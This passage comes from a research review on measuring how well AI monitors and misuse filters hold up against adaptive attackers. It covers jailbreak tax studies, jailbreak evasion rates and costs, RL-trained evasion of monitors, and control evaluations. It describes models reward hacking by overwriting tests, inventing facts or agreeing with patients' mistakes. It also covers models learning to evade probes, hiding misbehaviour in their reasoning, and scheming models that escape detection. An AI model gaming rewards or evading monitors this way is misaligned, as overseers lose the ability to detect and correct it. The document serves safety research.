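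The bootstrap can include uncertainty in the threshold. In each round, the tester resamples the harmless transcripts, sets a new threshold from them and applies it to the attacks' saved suspicion scores. This widens the interval but requires no new runs.

### Testing whether one frontier is lower

It helps to compare two monitors on the same tasks. Suppose two monitors review the same 150 attacks, each on a different task, and one misses 20 while the other misses 30. If each monitor had been tested on a separate, unrelated set of attacks, that difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.12). But suppose 15 of the attacks got past both monitors. The first then missed 5 that the second caught, and the second missed 15 that the first caught. If the monitors were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 4% of the time.

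Measuring a frontier requires adapting the attacks to each monitor, so only the tasks can be the same across monitors. *GraSP* (2026), which compares methods for building AI agents, uses a paired version of the hierarchical bootstrap that would suit this case. Each round draws one set of runs and tasks, scores both methods on it and records the difference. If the middle 95% of the differences excludes zero, the methods probably differ.

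The tester should choose the frontier attacks beforehand and use fresh data for the comparison. Berman and colleagues explain that the ordinary bootstrap is unreliable for the maximum of several results when the best two are nearly tied, as attacks from the same search often will be.

Testing at several stealth levels gives the tester several chances to find a difference, so a claim that one frontier is lower at *some* level needs a correction for multiple comparisons. *GraSP* uses Holm's correction, which for five comparisons requires the smallest *p*-value to be below 1%, the next below 1.25%, and so on. A claim that a frontier is lower at *every* level needs no correction, but it requires a clear difference at each one, so frontiers that touch anywhere will fail. A more practical claim is that the frontier is never higher by more than some small margin and is clearly lower at the levels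 that matter most.

### More trials don't fix an incomplete search

All these intervals describe the attacks the tester found, and they can be badly wrong as a guide to the frontier. Griffin and colleagues' reinforcement learning started from a prompt with a miss rate of 0.5%, with an interval of 0.0% to 1.9%, and training later raised the miss rate to 20.8%. Running the starting prompt ten times as often would have narrowed the interval without bringing it any closer to 20.8%.

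The 12.5% to 29.6% interval has a similar limit because it comes from a single training run. Another run with the same budget might have found better or worse attacks, and resampling transcripts doesn't measure that variation. A tester with enough resources should repeat the whole search several times and treat the searches as another level in the bootstrap. Even then, the interval would apply only to that search method.

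### Predicting the results of a larger search

Some methods try to predict what more effort would achieve. The rule from Feng and colleagues for repeated tries assumes that the attacker is fixed, that the tries are independent, and that the chances of success across requests follow a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1). It also gives an interval, calculated from the uncertainty in *α*. In the earlier example, which predicted 84% success within 1,000 tries with an *α* of 0.4, an *α* between 0.3 and 0.5 would give a range of 80% to 87%.

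The assumption about the distribution can fail. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) tried the method on requests that mostly succeeded either on nearly every try or rarely. The fitted curve didn't match even the results measured at 100 tries, so the paper made no predictions beyond 100. Any tester can compare the fitted curve with measured results before trusting a forecast.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each request's probability *p* of producing a harmful answer and study how the highest *p* grows as an attacker tries more different requests instead of repeating one. They predict that −ln *p* for the worst request shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. For example, if the worst of 100 requests succeeds 0.1% of the time and the worst of 1,000 succeeds 1% of the time, the worst of 10,000 should succeed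 about 5% of the time and the worst of 100,000 about 13%.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is useful for spotting a serious problem but too imprecise to place a point on a frontier. The method fits its line to only the ten highest values and assumes that later requests come from the same source as the tested ones, though they point out that real adversaries may adapt their requests. To use the method on a monitor, a tester could replace the chance of a harmful answer with the chance that an attack goes unflagged, but the same assumptions would apply.

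Neither method covers a search that learns as it goes, such as reinforcement learning. A straight line based on Griffin and colleagues' miss rates from about 5,500 to 16,400 training runs predicts a miss rate of about 28% at the final stage. The measured rate was 20.8%, with an interval reaching up to 29.6%. The search may have levelled off, but the data can't rule out that the true rate was still rising along the line.

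## Misuse filters: how much capability an attacker gives up to get past them

Someone who wants a chatbot's help with a weapon needs an answer that gets past the filter and is also correct. Jailbreaks, which are attacks that bypass a model's safeguards, often make the model less accurate or useful, and this loss is called the jailbreak tax. For a misuse filter, stealth is the chance that the filter lets a harmful exchange through, and effectiveness is how capable the model remains under the attack. The attacker's frontier is the greatest capability an attacker can keep at each level of stealth.

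### Harmless questions with known answers

That capability is hard to measure directly. Few people can tell a good weapon recipe from a bad one, and outside researchers rarely have an unguarded copy of the model for comparison. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got round both problems by making models refuse harmless questions. They trained Llama models to refuse questions about maths or biology, or simply instructed them to. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school maths problems to mention things like bombs, so that the model's existing safety training made it refuse. They then attacked the models, marked the answers and calculated

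jailbreak tax = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

"Accuracy before" is the accuracy of the original model, which answers freely. "Accuracy after" covers only the questions the attacked model answered, so an attack that rarely works but produces perfect answers has no tax. In the earlier frontier notation, accuracy after is *h* and the share of questions answered is *q*. Odd wording can lower accuracy by itself, so the baseline for the reworded problems was the model's accuracy on versions about unicorns and magic potions.

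Nikolić and colleagues tried eight attacks across five benchmarks and found that a model could lose up to 92% of its accuracy. One Llama model originally answered 93.9% of grade-school maths problems correctly, but the most damaging attack reduced this to about 8%, a 91% loss. On the reworded problems, some attacks got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the time, and the model lost at most 26% of its accuracy. How often an attack worked had no clear relation to how much it reduced accuracy.

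Three of the attacks caused almost no loss of accuracy in the main Llama model, so the refusal training itself had not damaged it. But each had a drawback for an ordinary user of a public chatbot. One required retraining the model, another required control over its standing instructions, and the third worked on fewer than 20% of the biology questions in one test. So in 2025 a defender could reasonably have hoped that most attackers would have to accept either a low success rate or a heavy loss of accuracy. The largest Llama model also lost about as much accuracy as the smaller ones, so there was no sign that the loss would shrink as models improved.

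### Stronger models lose less

A year later, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that it did shrink. The Anthropic team tested 28 attacks on five Claude models, using five multiple-choice benchmarks of biology and scientific reasoning. Most of the attacks came from people who had experience attacking deployed safeguards, including government testers and participants in the company's bug bounty.

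For each attack, Zhu and colleagues asked the questions in ten ways, such as requesting an immediate answer or careful reasoning first, and used the best result as the score. A real attacker would also look for the best way to ask, and no single way was best more than about 20% of the time. Picking the highest of ten results inflates the score, but the researchers scored the unattacked model the same way, so much of the inflation should cancel out.

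The table averages their results over the five benchmarks. They tested the strongest model, Opus 4.6, both normally and at maximum reasoning effort.

| Model | Accuracy without an attack | Average accuracy under attack | Average relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61% | 41% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 68% | 52% | 24% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 57% | 19% |
| Opus 4.5 | 78% | 68% | 12% |
| Opus 4.6 | 78% | 69% | 11% |
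| Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning | 84% | 76% | 7.7% |

Most of the final 7.7% loss comes from one benchmark on planning DNA cloning experiments, where the loss was 25%. The loss averaged 3.5% on the other four. The cloning benchmark seems to have only 33 questions, since all its scores without an attack are multiples of 1/33, so that result is less certain than the others.

Weaker models often failed because they couldn't understand the question after the attack had altered it. Zhu and colleagues audited transcripts from three models and found that understanding the altered question correlated strongly with accuracy (*r* = 0.79). Failure to understand the question may also explain why Nikolić and colleagues saw no improvement in larger models. Some of the attacks that reduced accuracy most used another model to rewrite the prompt, and if the rewriting obscured part of the problem, a more capable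 model could not necessarily recover it.

Relative loss in accuracy understates the damage to weak models because guessing earns some marks. On a four-option biology test, Haiku 4.5 fell from 82% to 55%, a relative loss of 33%. The loss was 47% if we count only accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing. For the strongest model, the same correction raises the loss only from 2% to 3%, so the gap between weak and strong models is wider than in the table.

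For an attacker, the capability that remains matters more than the percentage lost. Under attack, Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning still did better on every benchmark than Sonnet 4.5 did without an attack. The value of the remaining capability also depends on what other models the attacker could use. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) defines misuse uplift as the advantage that a strong, guarded model gives an attacker over a weaker model that doesn't refuse. If the weaker model scored 60%, the strongest Claude configuration would offer an advantage of 24 points without an attack and about 16 points under the average attack. A loss of less than a tenth of the model's accuracy would then remove about 30% of its value to the attacker. The jailbreak tax can therefore matter more than it first appears, if the attacker can't avoid it.

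### Why reasoning suffers most

The loss also depended on the task. Zhu and colleagues measured how much each benchmark relies on reasoning by comparing the unattacked models' best scores with their scores when answering immediately.

| Benchmark | Points gained by reasoning | Average loss, all models | Loss, strongest configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology facts relevant to weapons | 1 | 12% | 2% |
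| Laboratory protocols | 7 | 12% | 0% |
| Practical virology | 7 | 19% | 6% |
| Cloning experiments | 17 | 25% | 25% |
| Graduate-level science | 25 | 22% | 6% |

Zhu and colleagues suggest that handling the attack uses up some of the capacity a model needs for reasoning, and that small errors then build up over the steps. If an attack made each step of a solution 1% more likely to fail, a ten-step answer would fail about 10% more often and a fifty-step answer about 40% more often. They didn't test this explanation, and call the pattern suggestive because it rests on only five benchmarks. Nikolić and colleagues had found no increase in the tax as maths problems got harder.

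If errors build up, agents should lose more capability than chatbots, because they work through many steps. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training 30 open-ended biology research tasks. It scored 58.6% without an attack, and nine attacks reduced its score by 40% on average. The same model had lost between 8% and 15% on single questions.

This is weak evidence that filters protect agents better. Individual losses ranged from 1.7% to 76%, and a frontier depends on the best attack, not the average one. But the attacks that tried to stay hidden throughout a task failed to do so. Zhu and colleagues estimate that a real monitor could have seen and flagged between a quarter and three-quarters of each run, so the 1.7% loss doesn't belong on the frontier at a high level of stealth. They also adapted the attacks from ones designed for single questions,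 and think a more skilled attacker might preserve more of the agent's ability.

### One attack that settles the frontier

The 7.7% is an average over 28 attacks, most of which don't get past current filters. To see which ones an attacker could use, Zhu and colleagues ran each attack on 25 harmful biology requests and recorded how often Anthropic's filter, which protects three of the five models, let the exchange through. As Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* explains, this kind of filter judges each answer together with its question, because an answer can look harmless on its own. Zhu and colleagues then plotted each attack's evasion rate against the accuracy lost on the benchmarks.

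| Attack | Evasion | Capability lost |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack | 92–100% | Under 5% |
| Closest competitor | 84% on two of the three models | 10–14% |
| A few elaborate attacks | 52–92% | About a third |
| Most others | Near zero | Varied widely |

The automated attack in the first row removes the trade-off that the filter would otherwise seem to impose. It keeps at least 95% of the model's capability at every required level of evasion up to 92%. Without it, an attacker who needed 80% evasion could keep about 86% to 90% of the model's capability, and one who needed 90% could keep only about two-thirds, if they could reach that level at all. Because no attack can keep more than 100%, the other 27 attacks, and any that nobody has found yet, could raise this part of the frontier by at most five percentage points.

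One attack was enough to settle the matter only because the result counts against the filter, and searching for more attacks would add little here.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether stronger evasion makes the model's answers less accurate, using 135 variants of the automated attack, all from one search, on one model and the graduate-level science benchmark. Variants that the filter scored as less suspicious lost no more accuracy than the others (*r* = −0.07). Their explanation is that the part of the attack that misleads the filter leaves the question intact, so the model can ignore that part and answer normally. However, only six of the 135 variants were in the least suspicious group, so the test could have missed a modest loss of accuracy there. In Griffin and colleagues' tests, reinforcement learning attacks on an agent monitor also became stealthier without becoming less effective.

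### What the plot can't show

The evasion rates are based on only 25 requests. If 23 got through, the observed rate is 92%, but the Wilson interval runs from 75% to 98%. Zhu and colleagues also studied only one family of models and one company's filter. They expect the general trends to hold for other families but haven't tested this.

The two axes also come from different questions, with evasion measured on harmful requests and accuracy on harmless benchmarks. This assumes that an attack degrades answers to both equally. Because evasion means only that the filter didn't block the exchange, a refusal or a useless answer would presumably count as a success for the attacker. Grading the answers to the harmful requests that got through would be better, but it would again require experts to judge them.

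The plot doesn't give a false-alarm rate, so it can't show whether another filter would do better at the same rate. Filters also change over time. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August 2026 update to the biology filter on a newer model, Claude Fable 5, cut the filter's interventions by about 85%. The update was meant to reduce false alarms on subjects such as lab results and symptoms. After a change like this, a frontier measured in May would be out of date, and the company would have to measure it again.

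When Fable 5's filter intervenes, the system switches to a less capable model instead of simply refusing. Anthropic says in the model's system card that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well on cybersecurity tasks as Claude Opus 4.8, the model it falls back to. A blocked attacker may then still get some help. If *w* is the capability available from the weaker model, the attacker can expect

*q* × *h* + (1 − *q*) × *w*

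Suppose the stronger model is worth 95 to the attacker, the weaker model that answers blocked requests is worth 70, and the attack evades the filter half the time. The attacker can expect 82.5, compared with 47.5 if blocked requests got no answer. Even a perfect filter would leave the attacker with 70, unless the weaker model's own safeguards blocked the request.

### Time, money and skill

The plot makes no distinction between an attack that took a minute to write and one that took weeks. A third axis would show the effort needed to find each attack, and the frontier would then give the greatest capability at each level of evasion and effort. With effort included, a filter that fails against a well-funded group may still turn out to stop most people.

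Experts now need much longer to break the safeguards on some models. Davies, who leads the red team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that the time his team needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours between models released six months apart. Getting past safeguards took about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful content. But AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that its testers found weaknesses in every system they tried. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May 2026 that the same team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

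Davies also found that a model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. Together with Zhu and colleagues' results, this suggests that a successful attacker gains more from a stronger model, but that stronger models don't automatically take longer to break. Developers have to build that protection separately, which may delay releases. In November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had stopped general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up.

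Effort can also be measured in money. For Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a jailbreak is universal if it works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. They estimate the cost of finding one roughly as

price per query × candidates tried before success × queries per candidate

and they tested 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 that an experienced tester had put together.

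| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert | Average cost by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

An expert's attacks were about 12 times as likely to work as random ones on Grok 4.5 and about 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The capability an attacker gives up therefore depends heavily on skill, although the expert mostly exploited the same weak areas that random search had found.

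The dollar figures are much better for ranking models than for predicting what an attacker would pay. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which announced the results, gives $24 as the cost in Grok 4.5's weakest field, cybersecurity. A fuller method in the technical report accounts for near-duplicate attacks and the cost of confirming that an attack is reliable, and gives $206 for the same field. Both figures assume an attacker who already has the researchers' toolkit.

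The $14,000 figure doesn't apply to the automated attack in Zhu and colleagues' plot, because Timm and colleagues excluded all attacks that learn from the target's responses and name that one as an example. Timm and colleagues measured effort but not the accuracy of the answers, so their work doesn't show how much capability an attacker retains. Zhu and colleagues' plot does show this, but it leaves out effort. A full frontier would need both measurements for the same attack on the same filter.

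### Bans, patches and shared attacks

An attack that nearly always evades the filter once finished may have been flagged many times during development. Suppose an attacker needs 10,000 queries to develop such an attack, the filter flags half of them, and the company bans an account after 20 flags. The attacker would go through 250 accounts. If opening a new account takes five minutes, the bans add about 21 hours of work. If identity checks raise that to two hours, the bans add 500 hours.

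*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could include the jailbreak tax in a test. Paid testers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer plots how many they obtain against the time they spend. The developer grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the unguarded model's answer, so the curve reflects any helpfulness lost to the jailbreak. Constant bans would disrupt the test, so the developer instead tells testers when they would have been banned and adds time to their total. A separate team works out how much time to add by trying to get round the identity checks.

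The developer then compares the curve with an estimate of how long people would be willing to spend on causing harm. This lets the developer infer risk from effort, but that estimate relies on expert judgement and is probably much less reliable than the measured times.

Patching also increases the time an attacker has to spend. In Clymer and colleagues' example, a hypothetical developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours to block newly discovered attacks. If each new attack takes seven hours to find and works for a day, someone who needs the model's help for two weeks has to spend 98 hours finding attacks. If the developer never notices the first attack, the attacker spends only seven hours.

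All of this takes less effort once somebody shares a working attack, because the next person doesn't have to search for one. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks therefore scores how easily an attacker could obtain a technique separately from how much work it takes to use. An attack that is already public gets the highest score for discoverability, and one that takes months of specialist work to find gets zero. The scale's other two measures are how far the attack takes someone beyond their existing tools and how many kinds of task it works on. Adding up the four scores gives a convenient severity level, but a low level could mean either that the attack achieves little or that few people could find it. In the second case, the attack can quickly become serious if someone publishes it.

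Attackers can also try another company's model. If several models are good enough for their purpose, they can use whichever is cheapest to break, so a stronger filter on one mostly sends them to another. A filter that costs $14,000 to beat protects most when the model behind it can do something that the model costing $58 to break can't.

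## When the adversary is a model trained against the monitor

A monitor can face an adaptive adversary even when nobody is attacking it. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's attempts at many tasks and adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If a flag from the monitor lowers the score, the model may stop misbehaving, or it may learn to misbehave in ways the monitor misses, which often scores higher. *Why “training against scheming” is hard* compares the model to a trader whose bonus and promotion depend on profit and who, under enough pressure, learns to break the law in whatever way is hardest to detect.

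Griffin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to generate test attacks. A developer who penalises flagged behaviour in ordinary training may unintentionally run much the same search for attacks.

### Penalty weights and the frontier

The simplest way to use a monitor in training is to maximise

average task reward − *w* × average monitor score

where *w* is the penalty weight. If the monitor's score is 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise, a behaviour with stealth *q* has an average score of 1 − *q*. If it earns a reward of *h*, training looks for the highest *h* − *w* × (1 − *q*). This is the payoff of an adversary that keeps its gains when caught, with *w* as the cost of getting caught. Here *h* measures reward, so it stands for harm only if the cheating that earns more also does more damage.

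Suppose a model can either work honestly, which earns no extra reward and is never flagged, or cheat in one of three ways. The last four columns give the payoff at each weight.

| Behaviour | Extra reward | Stealth | *w* = 50 | *w* = 100 | *w* = 150 | *w* = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant cheating | 100 | 0.1 | **55** | **10** | −35 | −125 |
| Moderate cheating | 50 | 0.5 | 25 | 0 | −25 | −75 |
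| Subtle cheating | 20 | 0.9 | 15 | **10** | **5** | −5 |
| Honest work | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

Training produces blatant cheating when the weight is below 100, subtle cheating between 100 and 200, and honest work above 200. A tester could therefore train several copies of a model, each with a different value of this weight, and plot each copy as a point on the frontier.

No weight makes moderate cheating the best choice, because on a graph of reward against stealth it lies below the straight line between blatant and subtle cheating. The frontier bends inward there, and varying the weight can't find points on such a stretch. A tester who relied on that method would miss moderate cheating and put *F*(0.5) at 20 instead of 50. This error matters most for an adversary that can't average its risk over many attempts. An adversary that can would do better by alternating between blatant and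 subtle cheating, which gives an average reward of 60 at an average stealth of 0.5.

To find the missing point, the tester can run the monitor several times on each transcript to estimate the chance of a flag, then penalise only the part above 50%. With a penalty rate of 200, blatant cheating gets a reward of 100 − 200 × 0.4 = 20, subtle cheating also gets 20, and moderate cheating gets the most, 50.

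### A small model that learned to cheat

In November 2026, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested what such penalties do in practice. They studied reward hacking, in which a model games its reward instead of doing the task. Each of their three tasks had a loophole:

| Task | What the model should do | Loophole |
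|---|---|---|
| Coding | Solve programming problems | Overwrite the tests that grade the code |
| Medical chat | Give the answer a physician gave | Agree with a patient's mistaken suggestion |
| Biographies | Write an accurate, detailed paragraph | Invent facts to add detail |

The model was Qwen3-4B, a small open model, which answered without a chain of thought. One monitor was a probe that read the model's activations, and the other was a judge, a much larger language model that read its answers. In the coding task, the penalty for each flag equaled the reward for a correct solution. Wong and colleagues ran every setup ten times, with the training problems in a different order each time.

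Without a monitor, all ten runs on the standard coding problems ended in reward hacking, meaning hacks outnumbered correct solutions. Most runs still ended in reward hacking when either monitor's penalties were added. The penalised models also solved far fewer problems than a model trained without the loophole.

### Why lower accuracy could work as well or better

Wong and colleagues then simulated monitors that gave the right answer except in a set share of cases, chosen at random. Those with 90% and 70% accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors whose accuracy before training was the same or higher. A model can learn which hacks a real monitor tends to miss, but random errors have no pattern to learn.

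On the stealth-effectiveness frontier, a simulated monitor with 90% accuracy gives every hack a stealth of 0.1, so the model can't gain stealth by hacking differently. A real monitor may catch most hacks but give a few a stealth close to 1, and the model can find those during training. Adding random errors to a real monitor wouldn't remove its blind spots.

Part of the result may come from the size of the penalty. A successful hack earned 3.5, made up of 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that ran. An honest attempt earned about 1.55 on average, because the model solved roughly 35% of the problems around the time hacking took off. With a detection rate of *d* and a false-alarm rate of *f*, the penalty makes honesty pay better only if

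*w* × (*d* − *f*) > 3.5 − 1.55 = 1.95

The weight was 3, so *d* − *f* had to exceed 0.65. Wong and colleagues did this sum for the 90% monitor, and their measurements of the real monitors before training allow the same sum for those:

| Monitor | Accuracy | *d* | *f* | *d* − *f* | Payoff from hacking | Payoff from honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 0.80 | **1.25** |
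| Judge | 86% | 67.3% | 3.5% | 0.64 | **1.48** | 1.45 |
| Probe | 76% | 51% | 9.6% | 0.41 | **1.97** | 1.26 |
| Simulated, 70% | 70% | 70% | 30% | 0.40 | **1.40** | 0.65 |

Only the simulated 90% monitor rewarded honesty more than hacking from the start. The probe gave hacking about as large an advantage as the simulated 70% monitor did, so a weak penalty is enough to explain its failure. That explains the judge's result less well, because hacking and honesty began almost level under the judge, yet it did no better than a simulated monitor that left hacking 0.75 ahead. The most likely reason is that the judge's detection rate fell as the model learned what the judge missed.

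Two judges, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B, had almost the same accuracy before training, at 85% and 86%. But models trained with penalties from GLM 5.1, the more capable judge, solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with penalties from Qwen3 235B. Someone choosing a training monitor by its accuracy on saved transcripts would have had no reason to prefer GLM 5.1.

The simulated monitors require knowing which answers are hacks, so developers could use them for diagnosis but not in deployment. The results also come from one small model, and a larger one might learn subtler ways to cheat.

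### Too little penalty and too much

Wong and colleagues also tested the penalty at half and double its weight. At half weight, a hack would be worth 2.0 even with a perfect monitor, compared with 1.55 for an honest attempt. As expected from these values, light penalties did not reduce hacking, and the model hacked openly and accepted them.

Heavier penalties suppressed hacking more often but also led to more evasion. The worst case combined the double weight with a penalty proportional to the probe's score. In 40% of those runs, the model stopped attempting the task and produced useless answers that the probe scored as harmless. A tester who saw only that flags had fallen would have judged these runs successful.

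Making honest work more rewarding also helps. On an easier set of problems, only 60% of runs without a monitor ended in hacking. The model could already solve 49% of those problems before training. By the calculation above, that would lower the required *d* − *f* from 0.65 to 0.51, which is below the judge's 0.64.

Another option is to drop flagged answers from training instead of penalising them. Training then never rewards the model for turning a flagged answer into an unflagged one, though it still rewards any hack the monitor misses. With the probe, dropping answers stopped the model from shifting its activations to lower the score, but some runs still learned hacks that the probe had missed from the start. Even dropping every true hack failed in four of ten runs, because training still rewarded answers that overwrote the tests but also solved the problem, and the model learned to overwrite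 tests from those.

A monitor can raise more false alarms when it is used in training than when its flags go to human reviewers. In the medical task, the best version of the probe, which used a lower threshold, flagged 75% of saved hacks and 48% of harmless answers. That is too many false flags for human reviewers to read. Using this probe in training reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole, while the share of correct answers fell by only about one percentage point. This version also dropped flagged answers and used easier questions, so the result can't be attributed to the lower threshold alone.

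### Monitors can get worse with no cheating in sight

However, frequent false alarms during training can make a probe miss more hacking later. In one coding run with a very sensitive probe, the model never hacked. The probe wrongly flagged about 60% of its answers at first and almost none by the end. Wong and colleagues then tested the probe on saved examples of hacking, using the trained model's activations, and found that its detection rate had dropped from 89% to 48%. Training had raised the attacker's frontier for any later misbehaviour, although this could not be seen in the model's answers.

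This is a single run, but the same change appeared elsewhere. Wong and colleagues trained another probe on hacks from three earlier coding runs. The probe suppressed hacking when they repeated those runs and when they put the problems in a new order. But in the new runs, the shift in the model's activations lowered the probe's scores by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1.

How the monitor's verdict enters training also seems to matter. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), when two monitors affected training only through the reward, hacking stayed low in all three runs, and both monitors still flagged nearly all of a saved set of 278 hacks afterwards, with few false alarms. When the monitor's score was instead part of the loss that training minimises, none of the four monitors tested raised any alarms on the same responses in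 any run. Wong and colleagues found that a penalty in the reward can also blind a probe, so using the reward instead of the loss lowers the risk but doesn't remove it.

Keeping a second monitor out of training may be a weak safeguard. In three of the runs with the Qwen3 235B judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. On the same runs, the accuracy of three other judges that were not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. The intervals are wide, but even their lower ends are drops of more than 10%.

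Developers should therefore remeasure a monitor's frontier after any training that used its verdicts, using both known cases of misbehaviour and the model's current output. *we need 3rd party training run assessments* goes further, arguing that tests of the finished model alone can't establish whether it is scheming, that is, covertly pursuing goals of its own. It recommends that outside assessors also examine intermediate versions of the model, the training rewards and the developer's response to warning signs.

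### When reasoning stops revealing misbehaviour

The best-known warning about this kind of training is an older paper, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, which Baker, Huizinga and colleagues published in March 2025. They penalised reward hacking using a monitor that read the model's chain of thought. Wong and colleagues summarise the result as showing that the penalty can fail to stop the hacking and can train the model to write reasoning that hides it. They also cite later work suggesting that penalties based only on a model's outputs can have the same effect on its reasoning.

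METR's monitors caught GPT-5 much less often when they couldn't read its reasoning. Training that made the reasoning uninformative would probably reduce a monitor's detection rate by about as much, and reasoning that misled the monitor could reduce it by more.

The damage may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. This stage uses no monitor, so there is no verdict for the model to evade. Monitoring improved in all three kinds of damaged model tested, including one trained against a monitor.

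### Whether to penalise scheming at all

The case against penalties is stronger for scheming than for reward hacking, because a schemer that escapes detection may do much more damage than a program that cheats on its tests. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* sets out a simple model in which training can produce an aligned AI, a weak schemer that the monitor sometimes catches, or a strong schemer that it never catches. Penalties remove the weak schemers and, if they have no other effect, raise the probabilities of the other two results by the same factor.

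Suppose that before penalties, a model has a 60% chance of being aligned, a 30% chance of being a weak schemer and a 10% chance of being a strong schemer. If the penalties eliminate the weak schemer, the chances become about 86% aligned and 14% strong schemer. The developer is more likely to have an aligned model, but also more likely to have a dangerous one that the monitor can't detect. It has also lost the cases in which a flag would have warned it of a problem.

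Penalties could still be worthwhile if they taught the model to behave well in general. In this example, they would have to raise the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers from 6:1 to 9:1 just to keep the chance of a strong schemer at 10%. Nobody has measured that ratio, and it can't be inferred from the reward-hacking experiments, which tested only a small model on three narrow tasks.

### Training the monitor on what it missed

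Developers can also train the monitor instead of the agent. In *Adversarial Training Makes Scheming Monitors Harder to Evade* (December 2026), Merkelbach and Hobbhahn started with a monitor that scores transcripts from 0 (harmless) to 10 (egregious scheming). They trained an attacking model to conceal scheming that the monitor had caught, then trained the monitor on the concealed scheming it had missed.

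To compare the monitor before and after retraining, they took transcripts that both versions flagged and asked six language models to rewrite them to look harmless while keeping the scheming. None of the six had taken part in the training, though one was the model they had built the training attacker from. The retrained monitor was substantially harder for these attackers to fool. It also got modestly better at detecting scheming in general, including in new kinds of data.

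The gains against several attackers are good evidence that the monitor learned more than one opponent's habits, but weaker evidence that the whole frontier moved. The rewrites had to keep the original scheming, so the test measured stealth at a roughly fixed level of effectiveness and left out attackers who would accept a less effective attack. In the earlier example of monitors A and B, training A to catch more full-strength attacks would not affect an adversary that already prefers the medium one.

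The comparison also starts from transcripts that both versions flagged, so it leaves out any scheming that the retrained monitor newly misses, although the general improvement in detection makes it less likely that there are many such cases. The six attackers were prompted, and in the main tests by Griffin and colleagues, attacks from reinforcement learning went unflagged far more often than prompted ones. The most informative next test would therefore be to train a new attacker against the retrained monitor.

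A fair comparison also needs equal false-alarm rates, so the tester should set a separate threshold for each version of the monitor. At a fixed threshold, a version that added a point to every score would be harder to fool even if it were no better at detecting scheming, and reviewers would have more false alarms to read.

Apollo Research's *A scalable monitoring research agenda* (2026) proposes repeating this kind of training on a larger scale, at a cost of roughly $10 million to $100 million. Many different attackers and monitors would train against each other to produce a monitor that is hard for any off-the-shelf attacker to beat. The plan relies on the monitor improving each round while the models it will watch have no chance to adapt to it. If a developer later used the monitor's verdicts to penalise its own models, those models could adapt to it.

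## Using frontiers in control evaluations

In a control evaluation, testers instruct a model to attempt harm and check whether the safeguards around it would stop it. The test measures what the model could get away with, not how often it would try, so testers don't need to hide the test from the model. A developer whose safeguards do well can argue that they would hold even if the model were misaligned.

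Each test case pairs an ordinary request, the main task, with a harmful side task. Misses are easy to count because the side task is clearly defined. If an agent leaks a password as instructed and the monitor doesn't flag it, the monitor has clearly failed. Real transcripts are harder to score because people can disagree about whether an odd action was sabotage or a mistake.

### What developers publish

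System cards are reports that developers publish with new models. Griffin and colleagues point to control evaluations in recent system cards or safety reports from Anthropic (for Claude Opus 5.5), Google DeepMind (Gemini 4 Argon) and OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol). They class all three as tests of a monitor's miss rate on staged attacks. A miss rate doesn't count how often the attacks succeeded, as a joint rate would, or show what happens as the attacks or the threshold change, as a curve would.

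Miss rates from different companies are hard to compare because the companies attack their monitors in different ways. Anthropic used reinforcement learning for its Opus 5.5 card, while OpenAI used prompted attacks for its earlier GPT-6 Astra card. When Griffin and colleagues tried both methods on one monitor, reinforcement learning produced a miss rate more than three times as high. Two companies could therefore publish miss rates of 6% and 20% for equally good monitors.

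GovAI wants companies to report several other figures, including the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment and the time between an attack and its detection.

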